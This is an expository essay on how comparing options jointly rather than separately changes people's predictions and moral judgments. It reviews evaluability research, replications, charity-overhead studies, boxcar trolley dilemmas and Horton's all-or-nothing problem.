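Evidence from outside the laboratory is consistent with the theory but does not test it directly. Hsee and Zhang cited an econometric study by Bruno Frey and Alois Stutzer, which found that people with longer commutes were less satisfied with their lives even when they had larger homes or higher incomes. They also cited Bernard van Praag's observation that people's ratings of imaginary incomes differ more than people's ratings of their actual incomes. Adaptation could also explain much of this, since people may get used to a higher income but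 not to traffic.

They proposed imitating separate evaluation before choosing. A buyer of loudspeakers, for example, could listen to one pair, write down an impression, take a break, and then listen to the other pair in a different room. Knowing that people will experience only one option does not seem to be enough. The students who chose chocolates for others had been told this, and they still overestimated the larger one. This suggests that showing people two moral cases and asking them to imagine meeting each alone may not be a fair test of their judgments.

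### What survived replication

Anvari, Olsen and colleagues (2021), in *Misprediction of affective outcomes due to different evaluation modes*, repeated the poem and word studies with 824 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers. The poem study replicated. People who compared overpredicted the differences between 80, 160 and 240 sales, but not the difference between no sales and 80. The word study, in which participants copied and pasted words that the original students had read, did not replicate. Those who compared the tasks did not consistently overpredict the difference between 10 words and 25. Anvari and colleagues called the overall support mixed. FORRT's *Distinction Bias* entry, in its online atlas of replications, lists no other replication attempts, including of the chocolate study.

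The study that replicated was entirely hypothetical, while the one that failed compared predictions with a real experience. That failure does not refute the theory, because copying and pasting is tedious whatever the words are. But the claim about experience, which is needed to show that a reversal is a mistake, now depends heavily on the chocolate and noise studies.

Psychologists have also explained the gap between prediction and experience without comparison. In *Impact bias or underestimation?* (2016), Buechel, Morewedge and Jiao Zhang, Hsee's co-author, argued that a real experience takes up much of a person's attention and leaves less for details such as its size or length. Someone who only imagines the experience attends more to these details. If so, forecasters should overestimate the effect of large or long events and underestimate that of small or brief ones.

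If attention fully explains the error, people who predict one outcome alone will make it as much as people who compare. Students who predicted their feelings about a single word list did not make it, which favors Hsee and Zhang, but that study failed to replicate. Students who received one chocolate also made accurate forecasts, which favors Hsee and Zhang too. Attention and comparison may well both contribute to the error.

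The possibility of underestimation matters for moral judgment. Buechel and colleagues list milder forms of sexism among the events whose emotional pain forecasters have underestimated. The poem study suggests how comparison could make this worse. Someone who considers a demeaning remark alongside an assault may conclude that the remark hardly matters, much as the students thought little of 80 sales beside 240. Kelman complains of the same error in people who answer every misfortune with "It's not cancer."

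### From what feels better to what is better

The theory applies most directly to morality when one person chooses for another. Hsee and Zhang noted that lawyers decide for clients, parents for children and policymakers for constituents. Officials compare several options but the public experiences only the chosen one, so even a well-meaning official who shares the public's tastes may choose badly. Suppose a city can build a shelter with somewhat larger rooms beside a motorway, or one with smaller rooms on a quiet street. Officials comparing the plans may give too much weight to the extra floor space, which the families who move in will have nothing to compare with, and too little to the traffic they will hear every night.

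The argument assumes that an outcome is morally better to the extent that the people who live with it feel better, which no experiment can establish. Some people accept this premise or something close to it. The Happier Lives Institute's *Affective forecasting* (2025) treats people's actual feelings as the standard for deciding which global problems deserve priority. It warns that people often overestimate how much an event will affect happiness, and that the error is larger for some problems than for others. For instance, people asked how happy a blind person is tend to imagine themselves becoming blind, when they should imagine another person who has been blind for years.

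This example also shows that separate evaluation does not guarantee a good forecast. Hsee and Zhang count the difference between good and poor health as qualitative, so comparison should not exaggerate it much. People exaggerate it anyway, because they picture the change and forget the years of living with it. They can make this mistake even when they are thinking only about a blind person's life. Separate evaluation is closer to experience only in that the other option is absent.

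Many people reject the premise or accept it only in part. The economist Amartya Sen objected that people who have long been poor or oppressed may learn to be content with very little, which does not make their deprivation acceptable. Similarly, a doctor who hides a surgical error wrongs the patient, even if the patient never compares his outcome with another and feels fine.

#### Eighty lives and two hundred and forty

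Even someone who accepts the premise should not use the flat curve to value lives. If the numbers in the poem study were people rescued from a flood, someone who read about one rescue might feel almost equally glad whether it saved 80 people or 240, much like the respondents in the survey about birds in oil ponds. But the premise is about the feelings of the people affected, and the reader is not one of them.

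Nobody lives through the outcome "240 saved". Each of 240 people lives through the difference between drowning and surviving, which is as clearly qualitative as any difference can be. If survival is worth v to each of them, then saving n people is worth

n × v

and 240 rescues are worth three times as much as 80. The total rises in a straight line because it adds up steps, one for each person. The reader's flat curve predicts the reader's mood and leaves out 160 survivors. A few philosophers deny that benefits to different people can be added together. But if the 80 are among the 240, nobody has to add anything to see that the larger rescue is better, since it helps everyone the smaller one does and 160 more.

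This argument is consistent with Hsee and Zhang's advice. They advised against comparison except when a choice aims at some value other than a good experience and comparison is more likely to find the option with the most of that value. For example, an admissions officer looking for the applicants with the greatest academic potential should compare them all. Someone trying to save as many people as possible is in the same position.

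People judging one option alone can also correct a flat response to numbers by multiplying. Hsee and Zhang suggested that the separate-evaluation curve is closer to a step when people rely on feeling than when they calculate, an idea that Hsee and Yuval Rottenstreich developed in another 2004 paper. According to FORRT's *Music, Pandas, and Muggers* entry, a replication by Feldman and Tam supported part of this idea. The monetary value of a gift mattered less to people when the gift was music books than when it was cash. The effect was small (η² = 0.01, or about 1% of the variation in the ratings), and FORRT lists the overall outcome as mixed.

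Risk is another quantity that people cannot feel. If a new additive raises each person's chance of dying from 1 in 10,000 to 3 in 10,000, no consumer will notice the difference, but in a population of a million, 200 more people will die. An official who trusted separate evaluation because consumers experience only one level of risk would ignore these deaths.

Small losses can add up even within one life. As a pension is cut from generous to adequate, on the flat part of the curve, each cut may leave the pensioner about as happy as before. An official who treats every such cut as harmless can keep cutting until one takes the pensioner below the reference point, which would not have happened if the earlier cuts had not used up the margin.

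### Which moral differences people notice alone

These considerations suggest a rough division. Separate evaluation is better when a difference of degree falls within one person's life, the person will not compare, and the question is how the person will feel. Examples are the size of a room, a modest difference in salary and the loudness of a fan. Comparison, or calculation, is better for judging the number of people helped or harmed, the probability of harm, and the amount of a good that people value for reasons other than experiencing it. Relative pay can belong to either group, because colleagues who learn one another's salaries compare them. Hsee and Zhang made the same point about a dress for a party, where the guests will look at one another's clothes.

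The attributes people notice do not follow this division. *Seven (weak and strong) helping effects systematically tested* (Erlandsson, 2021) reports ten studies in which 9,187 participants considered medical projects that would treat a few patients. Some rated one project from 0 to 100, some rated two side by side, and others had to choose between two. The table gives some of the results, rounded to whole numbers, with each pair of ratings in the order the projects are named.

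| Projects | Separate ratings | Joint ratings | Chose the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 of 6 patients / 6 of 100 | 79 / 44 | 80 / 57 | 84% |
| 4 of 4 patients / 6 of 100 | 73 / 44 | 80 / 63 | 46% |
| 1 identified child / 3 unidentified | 80 / 80 | 63 / 87 | 13% |
| 6 patients now / 6 in a year | 73 / 70 | 81 / 58 | 99% |
| 4 patients now / 6 in a year | 69 / 70 | 80 / 71 | 80% |
| 6 children / 6 adults | 69 / 67 | 75 / 72 | 89% |
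| 6 who live healthily / 6 who smoke, drink and overeat | 64 / 65 | 70 / 63 | 81% |
| 6 women / 6 men | 70 / 71 | 71 / 70 | 78% |

The proportion of patients saved had by far the largest effect on people who saw one project. Kinship and identification also had some effect when the number of patients was equal. The number of patients had little effect. In the seven studies that used groups of six and four, treating two fewer patients lowered the average separate rating by at most 6 points, and in one study the rating rose by a point. Erlandsson also cites an experiment about polar bears, in which people offered no more to save 200 than 100 when they saw one number, but almost twice as much for 200 as for 100 when they saw both.

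Comparison led people to give more weight to the number of patients, as its defenders hope. People who saw one project rated the treatment of one identified child as highly as the treatment of three unidentified children, while people who saw both strongly preferred to treat three. Hardly anyone would defend the separate ratings. Erlandsson uses Li and Hsee's term "justifiability" for whether people think an attribute ought to influence a decision. The number of patients is highly justifiable but hard to evaluate alone, while a name and a photograph are easier to respond to but harder to defend as a reason.

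Timing is a harder case. When people rated the projects separately, they found treating four patients now as attractive as treating six in a year. When they compared the two, they rated treating the four much higher, and 80% of those who had to choose gave up two patients to avoid the delay. One could defend this choice by saying that plans for next year may fall through, or that a better treatment may arrive by then. Someone who thinks the date of an illness makes no moral difference will say that comparison led people to give up two patients by drawing their attention to the date. Preferences for children over adults and for patients with healthy habits over smokers also appeared in comparison but not in separate ratings. Whether comparison corrected an oversight or created a prejudice depends on whether age and past conduct should count.

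The preference for women came from having to choose, not from comparison alone. People rated projects for women and men almost equally even when they saw them side by side, but when they had to pick one, 78% chose the one for women.

These results also complicate the rule about qualitative differences. *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments* (2025) notes that, in research on consumers, the attribute people can evaluate alone is often qualitative, while the one that requires comparison is almost always quantitative. In Erlandsson's studies, categories such as child or adult and now or next year barely affected judgments of a project seen alone, while a percentage affected them strongly. Hsee and Zhang can explain this, because they define a qualitative difference as one that crosses the line between good and bad. Curing an adult is not bad, so people who see only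 that project have no reason to rate it lower. Treating 6 patients out of 100 does look bad, because it leaves 94 untreated. On their account, a moral difference affects separate judgments when it crosses a reference point, whether it is expressed as a number or a category.

Comparison can also change what an attribute means to people, which the two curves cannot represent. Because both curves rise in the same direction, a change of mode can alter the size of a difference on a single attribute but not the order of the options. Yet *The Closing-the-Gap Effect* reports a full reversal. Participants said how likely they were to buy candy from a student who was raising money. Those who saw one student were more likely to buy if the student was close to the goal (5.78 against 5.33). Those who saw both a student close to the goal and one farther away were more likely to buy from the one farther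 away (5.90 against 4.73). People probably see a student near the goal as a chance to help someone finish when they see that student alone, but as someone who needs less help when they also see a student who has raised less. The two groups differed over whether progress or need was the better reason to give, though neither misjudged how far the students had to go. Measuring anyone's happiness with the candy would not settle that difference.

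Fairness raises the same difficulty. Hsee and Zhang cited an observation by Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler that theorists of fairness compare alternative scenarios, whereas consumers seldom do when they judge a shop's fairness, so theorists dwell on factors that have little influence on consumers. An economist who wants to predict whether a price rise will cause resentment should therefore ask people about that rise alone. Their answers won't settle whether the rise is fair, because the economist still has to decide whether those factors are good reasons for calling it fair or unfair. If a shop charges one group of customers more than another and neither finds out, nobody will resent it, but those who paid more still have grounds for complaint.

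## What comparison does to moral judgments in experiments (2009–2017)

Hsee and Zhang could show that choosing the larger chocolate was a mistake by asking people how they felt afterwards. Nobody can check in this way whether one means of causing a death is worse than another. From 2009 onwards, psychologists tested whether comparison changes such judgments, and several nevertheless argued that it improves them. In most of their experiments, people who compared acts gave more weight to how much harm or good someone did and less to how the person did it. That is an improvement only if people who judge an act alone give too much weight to how someone does it.

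### Harm through an intermediary

In 2005 the drug company Merck sold a smaller company, Ovation, the rights to two cancer drugs. Ovation raised the price, and some patients' monthly costs went from $160 to $1,100. Paharia, Kassam and colleagues (2009), in *Dirty Work, Clean Hands*, turned the case into an experiment with 150 people. In the direct version, a company raises the price of a cancer drug from $3 to $9 a pill. In the indirect version, it sells the rights to a smaller company, which raises the price to $15. People who read one version rated how unethical the first company's behavior was, from 1 to 10. People who read both compared its behavior in the two cases on a scale from −5 (the direct case is much worse) to +5 (the indirect case is much worse).

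Two more experiments used the same design. In one, a developer either cleans up 40% of the toxic waste on a site before building homes there or sells the site to another developer, who cleans up none of it. In the other, an electricity producer either turns down its pollution controls and emits 25% more pollution or sells the plant to a firm that emits 75% more.

| Case | Direct harm, seen alone | Indirect harm, seen alone | Seen together |
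|---|---|---|---|
| Drug price | 6.85 | 5.05 | +0.94 |
| Toxic site | 7.09 | 5.80 | +1.17 |
| Pollution | 6.92 | 5.21 | +2.81 |

In all three cases, people who saw only one version judged the direct harm more severely, while people who saw both judged the indirect version worse. The indirect version always did more harm, so people who compared the two may still have thought that acting through someone else was a partial excuse, but given more weight to the extra harm. In the drug case, the first company also gained more from the indirect arrangement ($12 million against $10 million), which is another reason to judge it harshly.

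Paharia and colleagues therefore ran two experiments in which the price rose to $9 whatever the company did. They also added two indirect versions. In one, the company knew that the buyer would raise the price. In the other, it kept control and hired a second firm to sell the drug at $9 under that firm's name. In separate evaluation, 518 people in Kentucky each rated one version, while in joint evaluation, 43 people in Cambridge, Massachusetts, rated all four.

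| What the company did | Separate evaluation | Joint evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Raised the price itself | 7.45 | 5.92 |
| Sold the rights | 5.85 | 4.56 |
| Sold the rights, knowing the price would rise | 6.35 | 5.77 |
| Hired a firm to sell at the higher price | 6.62 | 5.76 |

People who saw one version were more lenient towards every indirect arrangement, including the one in which the company controlled the price. People who compared were more lenient only when they could not tell whether the company had foreseen or controlled the rise. This supports comparison better than the reversals do, because most people think that foreseeing a harm affects how much blame someone deserves, and those who compared gave no extra leniency when the company's foresight or control was clear. However, the joint group had only 43 people, which may be too few to rule out some leniency towards the other two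 arrangements. Seeing all four versions also made it obvious that they differed in the company's foreknowledge and control.

People may not need a second case to judge the sale more harshly. In another experiment, participants read that the company might have sold the drug to avoid bad press. Those who read this before rating the sale gave it 5.42, and those who read it afterwards gave it 4.40. Raising the price directly scored 6.36. One sentence about a motive thus removed about half of the leniency toward the sale, much as one sentence about the range of distortion had removed Hsee's reversal with the CD players.

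In the last experiment, 743 people rated, from 0 to 10, their own willingness to hire a cleaner directly for $7 an hour or to pay an agency $6.50 an hour for one. The minimum wage was $8. People who saw only one offer were somewhat more willing to use the agency than to hire directly (3.61 against 3.05, p = .06), while people who saw both preferred to hire directly (3.92 against 3.44). Comparison made people favour the better-paid arrangement, but it also made them more willing to hire someone directly for less than the minimum wage, probably because $7 looked more acceptable beside $6.50.

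Paharia and colleagues did not think joint evaluation was automatically better, because it can lead people to discount things they appreciate better by intuition. They called the leniency towards indirect harm irrational mainly because neither foreknowledge nor control could fully explain it, and because it shrank when people thought about motives. Both are good reasons to distrust the separate ratings, and neither depends on how people ranked the acts in joint evaluation.

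### Feelings that count for less

*Joint evaluation as a real-world tool for managing emotional assessments of morality* (2011), by Max Bazerman and co-authors, drew on findings of this kind to recommend joint evaluation as a way for decision makers to manage their emotional responses. Moral problems often provoke emotions, which lead to an intuitive sense of right and wrong. These emotions can inform a judgment, but they can also cause ethical failures that a more deliberate process would avoid. A hospital or a company could adopt joint evaluation by presenting two cases together instead of one, without persuading anyone to be less emotional.

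The advice rests on two assumptions, that comparison weakens the influence of emotion and that the emotion was leading people astray. Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron tested the first in 2011 with four online experiments. People saw public policies either singly or in pairs, judged how much priority each should have, and reported their emotional responses to the problem it addressed. The strength of their emotions was a better predictor of the priority they gave a policy when they saw it alone than when they saw it with another.

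Comparison hardly changed people's emotions. In the first experiment, people answered yes to 52% of the questions about emotion when they saw one policy and to 54% when they saw two. In the second, the average response was 4.5 on a seven-point scale in both modes. People who compared therefore felt about as strongly as the others, but their feelings affected their priorities less. Ritov and Baron found evidence that evaluability was the reason, and no sign that emotion about one problem spread to the other. Asking people to rank several proposals also reduced the effect of emotion.

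The second assumption is harder to support. Ritov and Baron also found evidence that the importance of a problem can affect how people feel about it. If someone is upset about a problem partly because it is serious, the emotion partly reflects a judgment about its seriousness, and a method that reduces the emotion's influence may discard that judgment too. Whether this loss matters depends on what people can learn from the comparison instead, which is a good deal when one policy plainly helps more people than another.

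### Overheads and lives saved

Donations to charity provide the best evidence that comparison can correct a moral mistake. Many donors prefer charities that spend little on administration, although studies have found no correlation between a charity's overheads and how much good it does per dollar. In *The evaluability bias in charitable giving* (2014), Caviola, Faulmüller and colleagues asked 94 Americans how much they would hypothetically give, up to $500. Out of every $1,000, one charity spent $600 on administration and saved five lives with the rest, while the other spent $50 and saved two. People who saw only one charity offered an average of $156 to the charity that saved five lives and $254 to the one that saved two. People who saw both offered an average of $310 to the first and $102 to the second.

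A second study, with 201 people, used three charities that each saved five lives per $1,000 but spent 5%, 30% or 90% on administration. A fourth saved two lives per $1,000 and spent 5% on administration. Some people saw one charity, and others saw one of the first three beside the fourth.

| Charity | Average offer, seen alone | Average offers, seen with the two-life charity |
|---|---|---|
| 5% overheads, five lives | $284 | $358, with $60 to the other |
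| 30% overheads, five lives | $192 | $294, with $143 to the other |
| 90% overheads, five lives | $117 | $241, with $161 to the other |
| 5% overheads, two lives | $316 | |

People who saw only one charity with 5% overheads offered no more if it saved five lives than if it saved two. That should disturb anyone who gives in order to save lives. People who compared two charities gave more to the one that saved five lives in every pair, though the difference was not statistically significant when that charity's overheads were 90% (p = .064).

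Donors who compared charities still gave the five-life charity $117 less when it spent 90% on administration than when it spent 5%. The figure of five lives per $1,000 already accounts for administrative spending, so a donor who cares only about lives has no reason to give less because of it. Caviola and colleagues concluded that people also value low overheads for their own sake, although some may have taken high overheads as a sign of waste or corruption. They conceded that their studies do not show that people misjudge their own values. A donor who sees only one charity and doesn't know whether five lives per $1,000 is a lot may reasonably judge it by its overheads. The offers made in separate evaluation look mistaken because donors lacked a fact that they could have learned and that most of them would probably have wanted to know.

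The result was weaker when the charities reduced carbon dioxide emissions. As before, people who saw only one charity gave more if it had low overheads, but those who saw both did not reliably give more to the charity that removed 500 tons per $1,000 than to the one that removed 200. Seeing two numbers together does not help much if people have little idea what the difference means in practice.

In a fourth study, Caviola and colleagues tried to help people judge a charity without comparing it to another. They told one group that the charity saved two lives and another that it saved two of every ten people at risk. The first group offered $287 on average, and the second offered $224. The second description made the charity easier to evaluate, but would not necessarily help donors choose well, because the proportion of people a charity saves does not show how many lives it saves per dollar.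 Judged by proportion, a charity that saved two people out of two would look excellent.

In *Does the evaluability bias hold when giving to animal charities?*, Spiteri (2022) repeated the first study with 125 people in Britain and ran a version about saving animals with another 125. The donations were hypothetical, but Spiteri gave 5% of the amounts to real charities. In each pair below, the charity on the left has 60% overheads and saves five lives per £100, and the one on the right has 5% overheads and saves two.

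| Lives saved | Separate evaluation | Joint evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Human | £64.60 / £78.60 | £65.10 / £34.90 |
| Animal | £48.00 / £61.60 | £58.70 / £41.30 |

The reversal appeared again for human lives, although the preference in separate evaluation was only just significant on a one-sided test (p = .045). For animals, the preference in each mode fell slightly short of significance (p = .078 and p = .058). FORRT's *The evaluability bias in charitable giving* entry lists this as the only replication and records it as successful. The joint averages add up to the whole £100 that people could give, so giving more to one charity meant giving less to the other. People who saw only one charity did not have to make that trade-off, which may account for part of the change.

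### Two runaway boxcars

The charities differed in how many lives they saved and how much they spent on administration, and few people would defend administrative spending as a matter of moral principle. A harder test sets the number of lives against a principle that some philosophers defend. In *If You're Going to Do Wrong, at Least Do It Right* (2017), Barak-Corren, Chia-Jung Tsay, Fiery Cushman and Bazerman designed such a test from the trolley problem, which the philosophers Philippa Foot and Judith Jarvis Thomson made famous. In its usual versions, a runaway train is about to kill five people. Most people would flip a switch to send it down a side track, where it will kill one person instead, but would not push someone off a footbridge into its path to stop it.

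These two cases differ both in whether the rescuer touches the victim and in whether the rescue depends on the victim's death or injury. To isolate the second difference, Barak-Corren and Bazerman replaced the push with a switch. In the drop dilemma, a boxcar is heading towards five workers. Flipping the switch opens a trapdoor and drops a large man onto the track, where his body slows the boxcar enough for the five to escape. In the divert dilemma, a boxcar is heading towards three workers, and flipping the switch sends it down a side track, where it kills one. Only the rescue in the drop dilemma depends on harming the victim, since diverting the boxcar would save the three workers even if the side track were empty.

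In joint evaluation, both emergencies happened at once. The participant stood between the two tracks and had time to flip one switch or neither. Each choice fits one of three principles:

- Utilitarianism, in the simple form used here, tells people to produce the best outcome, so they should drop the man.
- The intention principle, which philosophers call the doctrine of double effect, forbids harming someone as a means to an end but can permit harm that a person foresees without intending it. It favors diverting the boxcar.
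- The action principle forbids causing harm at all, whatever the benefits, so people should flip neither switch.

| Choice | Deaths the participant causes | Deaths the participant intends | Total deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Divert | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 8 |

When someone faces the divert dilemma alone, the utilitarian principle and the intention principle both favor acting. They favor different switches only when the drop dilemma is also present.

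In Experiment 1, 300 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk answered the question "What would you do?" Among those who saw only one dilemma, 75.5% of the people asked about diverting the boxcar said they would do it, and 41% of the people asked about dropping the man said they would. Of those who saw both dilemmas, 44.7% chose to drop the man, 18.1% to divert the boxcar and 37.2% to do neither. Experiment 2 repeated this with two new groups because a reviewer had pointed out that people might think they should drop the man but be unable to bring themselves to do it. One group of 201 people answered what they would do, and another of 309 answered what they should do. In joint evaluation, the two groups' answers were nearly the same.

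Barak-Corren and Bazerman described the result as a dramatic reversal between dropping and diverting. Part of it, however, would have occurred even if nobody had changed their mind. A person who is willing to flip either switch has to pick one when both emergencies happen together, and will probably save the five. Write D for the proportion who would drop the man when they see that dilemma alone, and V for the proportion who would divert the boxcar. If everyone who would drop would also divert, and everyone willing to do both saves the larger group, the proportions in joint evaluation should be

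drop = D, divert = V − D, neither = 1 − V

The table compares these expected proportions with the choices people made.

| Question | Expected: drop / divert / neither | Observed: drop / divert / neither |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, "would" | 41% / 35% / 25% | 45% / 18% / 37% |
| Experiment 2, "would" | 41% / 46% / 13% | 43% / 23% / 34% |
| Experiment 2, "should" | 38% / 35% / 27% | 46% / 19% / 36% |

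Even if comparison had no effect, dropping should have been more popular than diverting in two of the three groups. But in every group, only about half as many people diverted the boxcar as we would expect from the separate answers. If some people would drop but not divert, or would do either but prefer to divert, the expected figure for diverting would be higher and the shortfall larger. Most groups had about 100 people, so each figure could easily be off by several percentage points, but the pattern is consistent. Comparison made diverting less attractive. Most of the people it affected seem to have decided to do nothing, and only a few to drop the man.

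The usual account of joint evaluation predicts a different result. According to Joshua Greene's dual-process theory, utilitarian judgments come from controlled thinking, and prohibitions on harmful acts come from more automatic, often emotional responses. If comparison encourages controlled thinking, it should make people more utilitarian. Barak-Corren and Bazerman suggested several reasons why it had so little of this effect. People could already see how many lives were at stake in each dilemma alone, so comparison added little. Refusing to act can also be a moral choice, whereas a shopper who refuses both servings of ice cream gains nothing. And some people may have done nothing because the decision was too unpleasant.

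Participants in Experiment 2 also said what they would choose if their first choice were unavailable. Of the 30 people in the "would" group who had flipped neither switch, 19 now chose to drop the man and 9 chose to divert the boxcar. In the "should" group, the figures were 18 and 11 out of 32. With these answers added to the original choices, dropping the man stood at about 65% in both groups. Those who had first refused to act had not necessarily abandoned their principle. Each switch kills one person, so someone who objects to all killing can prefer the one that saves five and still object to both.

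The 330 people in Experiment 3 judged how moral it would be to flip a switch, so inaction was no longer part of the question. On a scale from 1 to 10, those who saw one dilemma rated diverting 6.04 and dropping 5.00. Those who saw both used a scale from −5 (dropping is much better) to +5 (diverting is much better), and their average was −0.45, with a confidence interval from −0.87 to −0.02. The preference reversed, but people who compared the dilemmas favored dropping the man only slightly, although it saved two more lives.

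Comparison also did not lead people to agree. The two largest groups in joint evaluation were those who would kill one man to save five and those who would kill nobody. Barak-Corren and Bazerman warned that a search for consistent principles may divide people into opposite camps. Each camp applies one rule to both dilemmas, so both could pass the coherence test, and the test gives no reason to prefer either.

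### A distinction that is hard to put into words

Barak-Corren and Bazerman attributed the decline in diverting to which rules people can easily put into words. They argued that people who face both dilemmas look for one rule that covers both. "Save the most lives" and "do no harm" are easy to state, while a rule that permits diverting but forbids dropping is not. In a 2006 study by Cushman, Liane Young and Marc Hauser, a large majority of people who judged the footbridge and the side track differently could not justify the difference, and only a few clearly appealed to intention.

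The results may mean that comparison removes an arbitrary distinction. In both dilemmas someone flips a switch, and an innocent person dies so that others can live. If people treat the two deaths differently and cannot explain why, they may be reacting to a detail that would not matter to them on reflection. Comparison has reduced the influence of such details elsewhere. Barak-Corren and Bazerman cite an experiment by Iris Bohnet, Alexandra van Geen and Bazerman, in which employers who evaluated one candidate preferred men for mathematical tasks and women for verbal ones, while employers who compared candidates chose by past performance. The distinction between intended and foreseen harm can also lead to worse outcomes. *Perceived morality of direct versus indirect harm* (Ziano, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes how some Catholic hospitals in the 1960s refused to perform an abortion on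 a pregnant woman whose life was in danger but agreed to remove her womb. The fetus died either way, and the operation also left the woman infertile.

The opposite reading is that comparison makes people drop a sound distinction because they cannot put it into words. A rule can be sound even if the people who follow it cannot state it. English speakers know that "a big red ball" is right and "a red big ball" is wrong, but few can say why. Philosophers have stated the intention principle clearly. The man above the trapdoor is in no danger until somebody decides to use his body as a brake, and many people believe that nobody may use a person in this way, even to save several others. The worker on the side track dies too, but the rescuer does not need him there. If this is a good reason to judge the two cases differently, then people who compared them gave up a correct judgment because an easier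 rule was available.

The hiring experiment doesn't help us choose between these readings, because almost everyone agrees that an employer should hire the person who will do the job best, whereas people disagree about whether intention matters morally. Explaining the intention principle to people before they compare the cases would be more informative. If many of them then diverted the boxcar, people who compared without the explanation had probably just been unable to state the principle. If they understood the principle and still ignored it, that would suggest they did not find it convincing, which Barak-Corren and Bazerman accept is possible. Some evidence suggests that being able to state the principle is not enough. Several studies found that people judged diverting less permissible after considering the footbridge. In one of them, from 2012, Eric Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that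 the order of the cases affected professional philosophers about as much as other people, although philosophers are much more likely to know the doctrine.

Both readings also assume that people give up the distinction when they compare, which is not always true. Ziano and colleagues twice repeated an experiment in which people compare two acts with the same outcome. In one scenario, a zookeeper can stop a parasite by painlessly poisoning the animals in which it breeds, which wipes out five species, or by poisoning the parasite itself, which wipes out five species as a side effect. When the numbers were equal, people who saw both acts together still thought it somewhat worse to harm the animals as a means. On a scale where −1 means that poisoning the parasite is more wrong and +1 that poisoning the animals is, the average was 0.33 among 46 students in Hong Kong and 0.26 among 314 Americans.

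In the boxcar experiments, diverting led to two more deaths than dropping the man, so someone who gave intention some weight, but less than the value of two lives, would drop him. The results may therefore show how much people are willing to sacrifice for the distinction rather than that they reject it. A version in which each switch saved five people would separate these possibilities. People who regard the intention principle as an absolute prohibition would still divert despite the two extra deaths, and the joint choices suggest that fewer than a quarter of participants regarded it that way.

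Ziano and colleagues also used a scenario whose results count against the expectation that comparison exposes arbitrary distinctions. An official wants to stop a former alcoholic from receiving the next available liver, and can either lower the man's priority score by 20 points or raise everyone else's by 20. The two acts are equally deliberate and have the same effect on his place in line. People who saw them side by side still tended to think that lowering his score was worse (0.33 in Hong Kong and 0.15 among the Americans).

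People may draw some moral distinctions only when they can compare cases. In a 2025 experiment, *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments* tested whether joint evaluation would weaken omission bias, the tendency to judge harm by action more severely than equal harm by inaction. More effective treatments did better in joint evaluation, whether patients had to endure side effects or untreated symptoms, but no omission bias appeared in either mode. Each participant saw only one type of harm, and the researchers suggested that the bias "may be inherently comparative". If they are right, the extra refusals in the boxcar experiments might come from seeing two harmful acts together rather than from a principle people already held.

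### The influence of a third option

The intention principle cannot explain every effect of comparison on trolley judgments. In 2011 Christopher Shallow and two colleagues asked people to rate pushing someone in front of a runaway train, diverting the train, and doing nothing. Pushing always led to one death and doing nothing to five, while diverting led to four deaths in one version and two in another. According to Barak-Corren and Bazerman, whichever option had nearly the same death toll as diverting received a lower rating.

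The lower rating for pushing may be justified, because when diverting the train would leave only two people dead, pushing someone saves just one more life and is harder to excuse. But people also rated doing nothing lower when diverting would save only one person than when it would save three, even though standing by is easier to defend when fewer people could be saved. The similarity between the death tolls appears to have lowered this rating despite the moral reasons for a higher one. Barak-Corren and Bazerman avoided the problem by placing the death toll from diverting exactly halfway between the other two, at six deaths against four and eight. Outside a laboratory, options are seldom so evenly spaced, and someone who adds an option can change how people judge the others.

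Removing an option can also have a large effect, as it did when participants could no longer refuse to act. Barak-Corren and Bazerman suggested that when managers delay laying off one of two good employees or closing a failing program, organizations could offer them only choices that involve action. This makes sense if managers delay because the decision is painful. But if they delay because they think the harm would be wrong, whoever designs the choices has decided the moral question for them.

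## Why neither mode was trusted on its own (2017–2020)

An extra option can change a moral judgment for a good reason or a bad one. Sometimes the agent could have chosen it, which makes it morally relevant. A lifeguard who pulls one swimmer from the sea deserves praise if nobody could have saved more, but blame if the boat had room for another swimmer drowning beside it. At other times only the judge sees the extra option, as when the judge reads a report of what another lifeguard did last summer. The report may help the judge decide whether one rescue was a good result, but it does not change what the first lifeguard could have done.

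Experiments on joint evaluation have mixed changes in the decision people face with changes in how they judge the same act. In the boxcar studies, people who saw both dilemmas could flip only one switch, so they faced a different decision from people who saw a single dilemma. The drug company's choices stayed the same whether a reader saw one version of the story or two, so a reader who judges the company differently after seeing the second version has changed their mind about the same act.

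### Two children and one sacrifice

The philosopher Joe Horton's "all or nothing problem", published in 2017, shows how much an available alternative can matter. Two children face a deadly threat. A bystander can do nothing, save one child at the cost of both arms, or save both children at the same cost. Horton's argument runs as follows:

1. The bystander may save neither child, because the sacrifice is so great.
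2. It is wrong to save only one, because saving both costs no more.
3. If one act is permissible and another is wrong, a person ought to do the first rather than the second.
4. So the bystander ought to save neither child rather than save only one.

The conclusion is hard to accept. If the bystander dislikes one of the children and is willing to save only the other, the argument would discourage the bystander from saving either.

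Horton's solution depends on what the bystander is willing to do. Someone unwilling to lose their arms for either child is permitted to save neither. Someone willing to lose them for one child can't use the cost as an excuse, and so ought to save both or, failing that, one. Pummer (2019), in *All or Nothing, but If Not All, Next Best or Nothing*, raised two difficulties. On Horton's view, nobody who makes a sacrifice for others goes beyond their duty, because their willingness to make it made it a duty. Misers also seem to have less demanding duties than generous people on this view, since a person who is willing to give up their arms but keeps them has acted wrongly, while a person who was never willing has not.

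Pummer rejects the third step instead. Suppose a person can save a hundred children by dying in a pit of red-hot coals, or can die the same way and also prevent another child from losing a foot. Doing nothing seems permissible, and saving only the hundred seems wrong, since saving the foot as well requires no further sacrifice. But it would be absurd to say that someone who won't save the foot ought to let the hundred die. Pummer proposes a conditional permission, under which a person who is not going to do the best thing may do the next best.

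A judge who hears only that a bystander gave up both arms to save a child will probably call the act heroic, but one who also hears that the bystander could have saved a second child without any further sacrifice will call it wrong. The first judge cannot learn of that option by thinking carefully about the lone case. Many donors are in a similar position to the bystander. They can usually send the same money to another charity, but evaluating one charity's appeal separately hides that alternative.

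Horton's case also shows that the wording of a question matters. Saving one child may be wrong but still better than saving none, even though saving none is permissible. People asked which act is better may therefore rank the two acts differently from people asked which is permissible, without disagreeing. An experimenter who changes both the question and the mode of evaluation could mistake the effect of the wording for a reversal.

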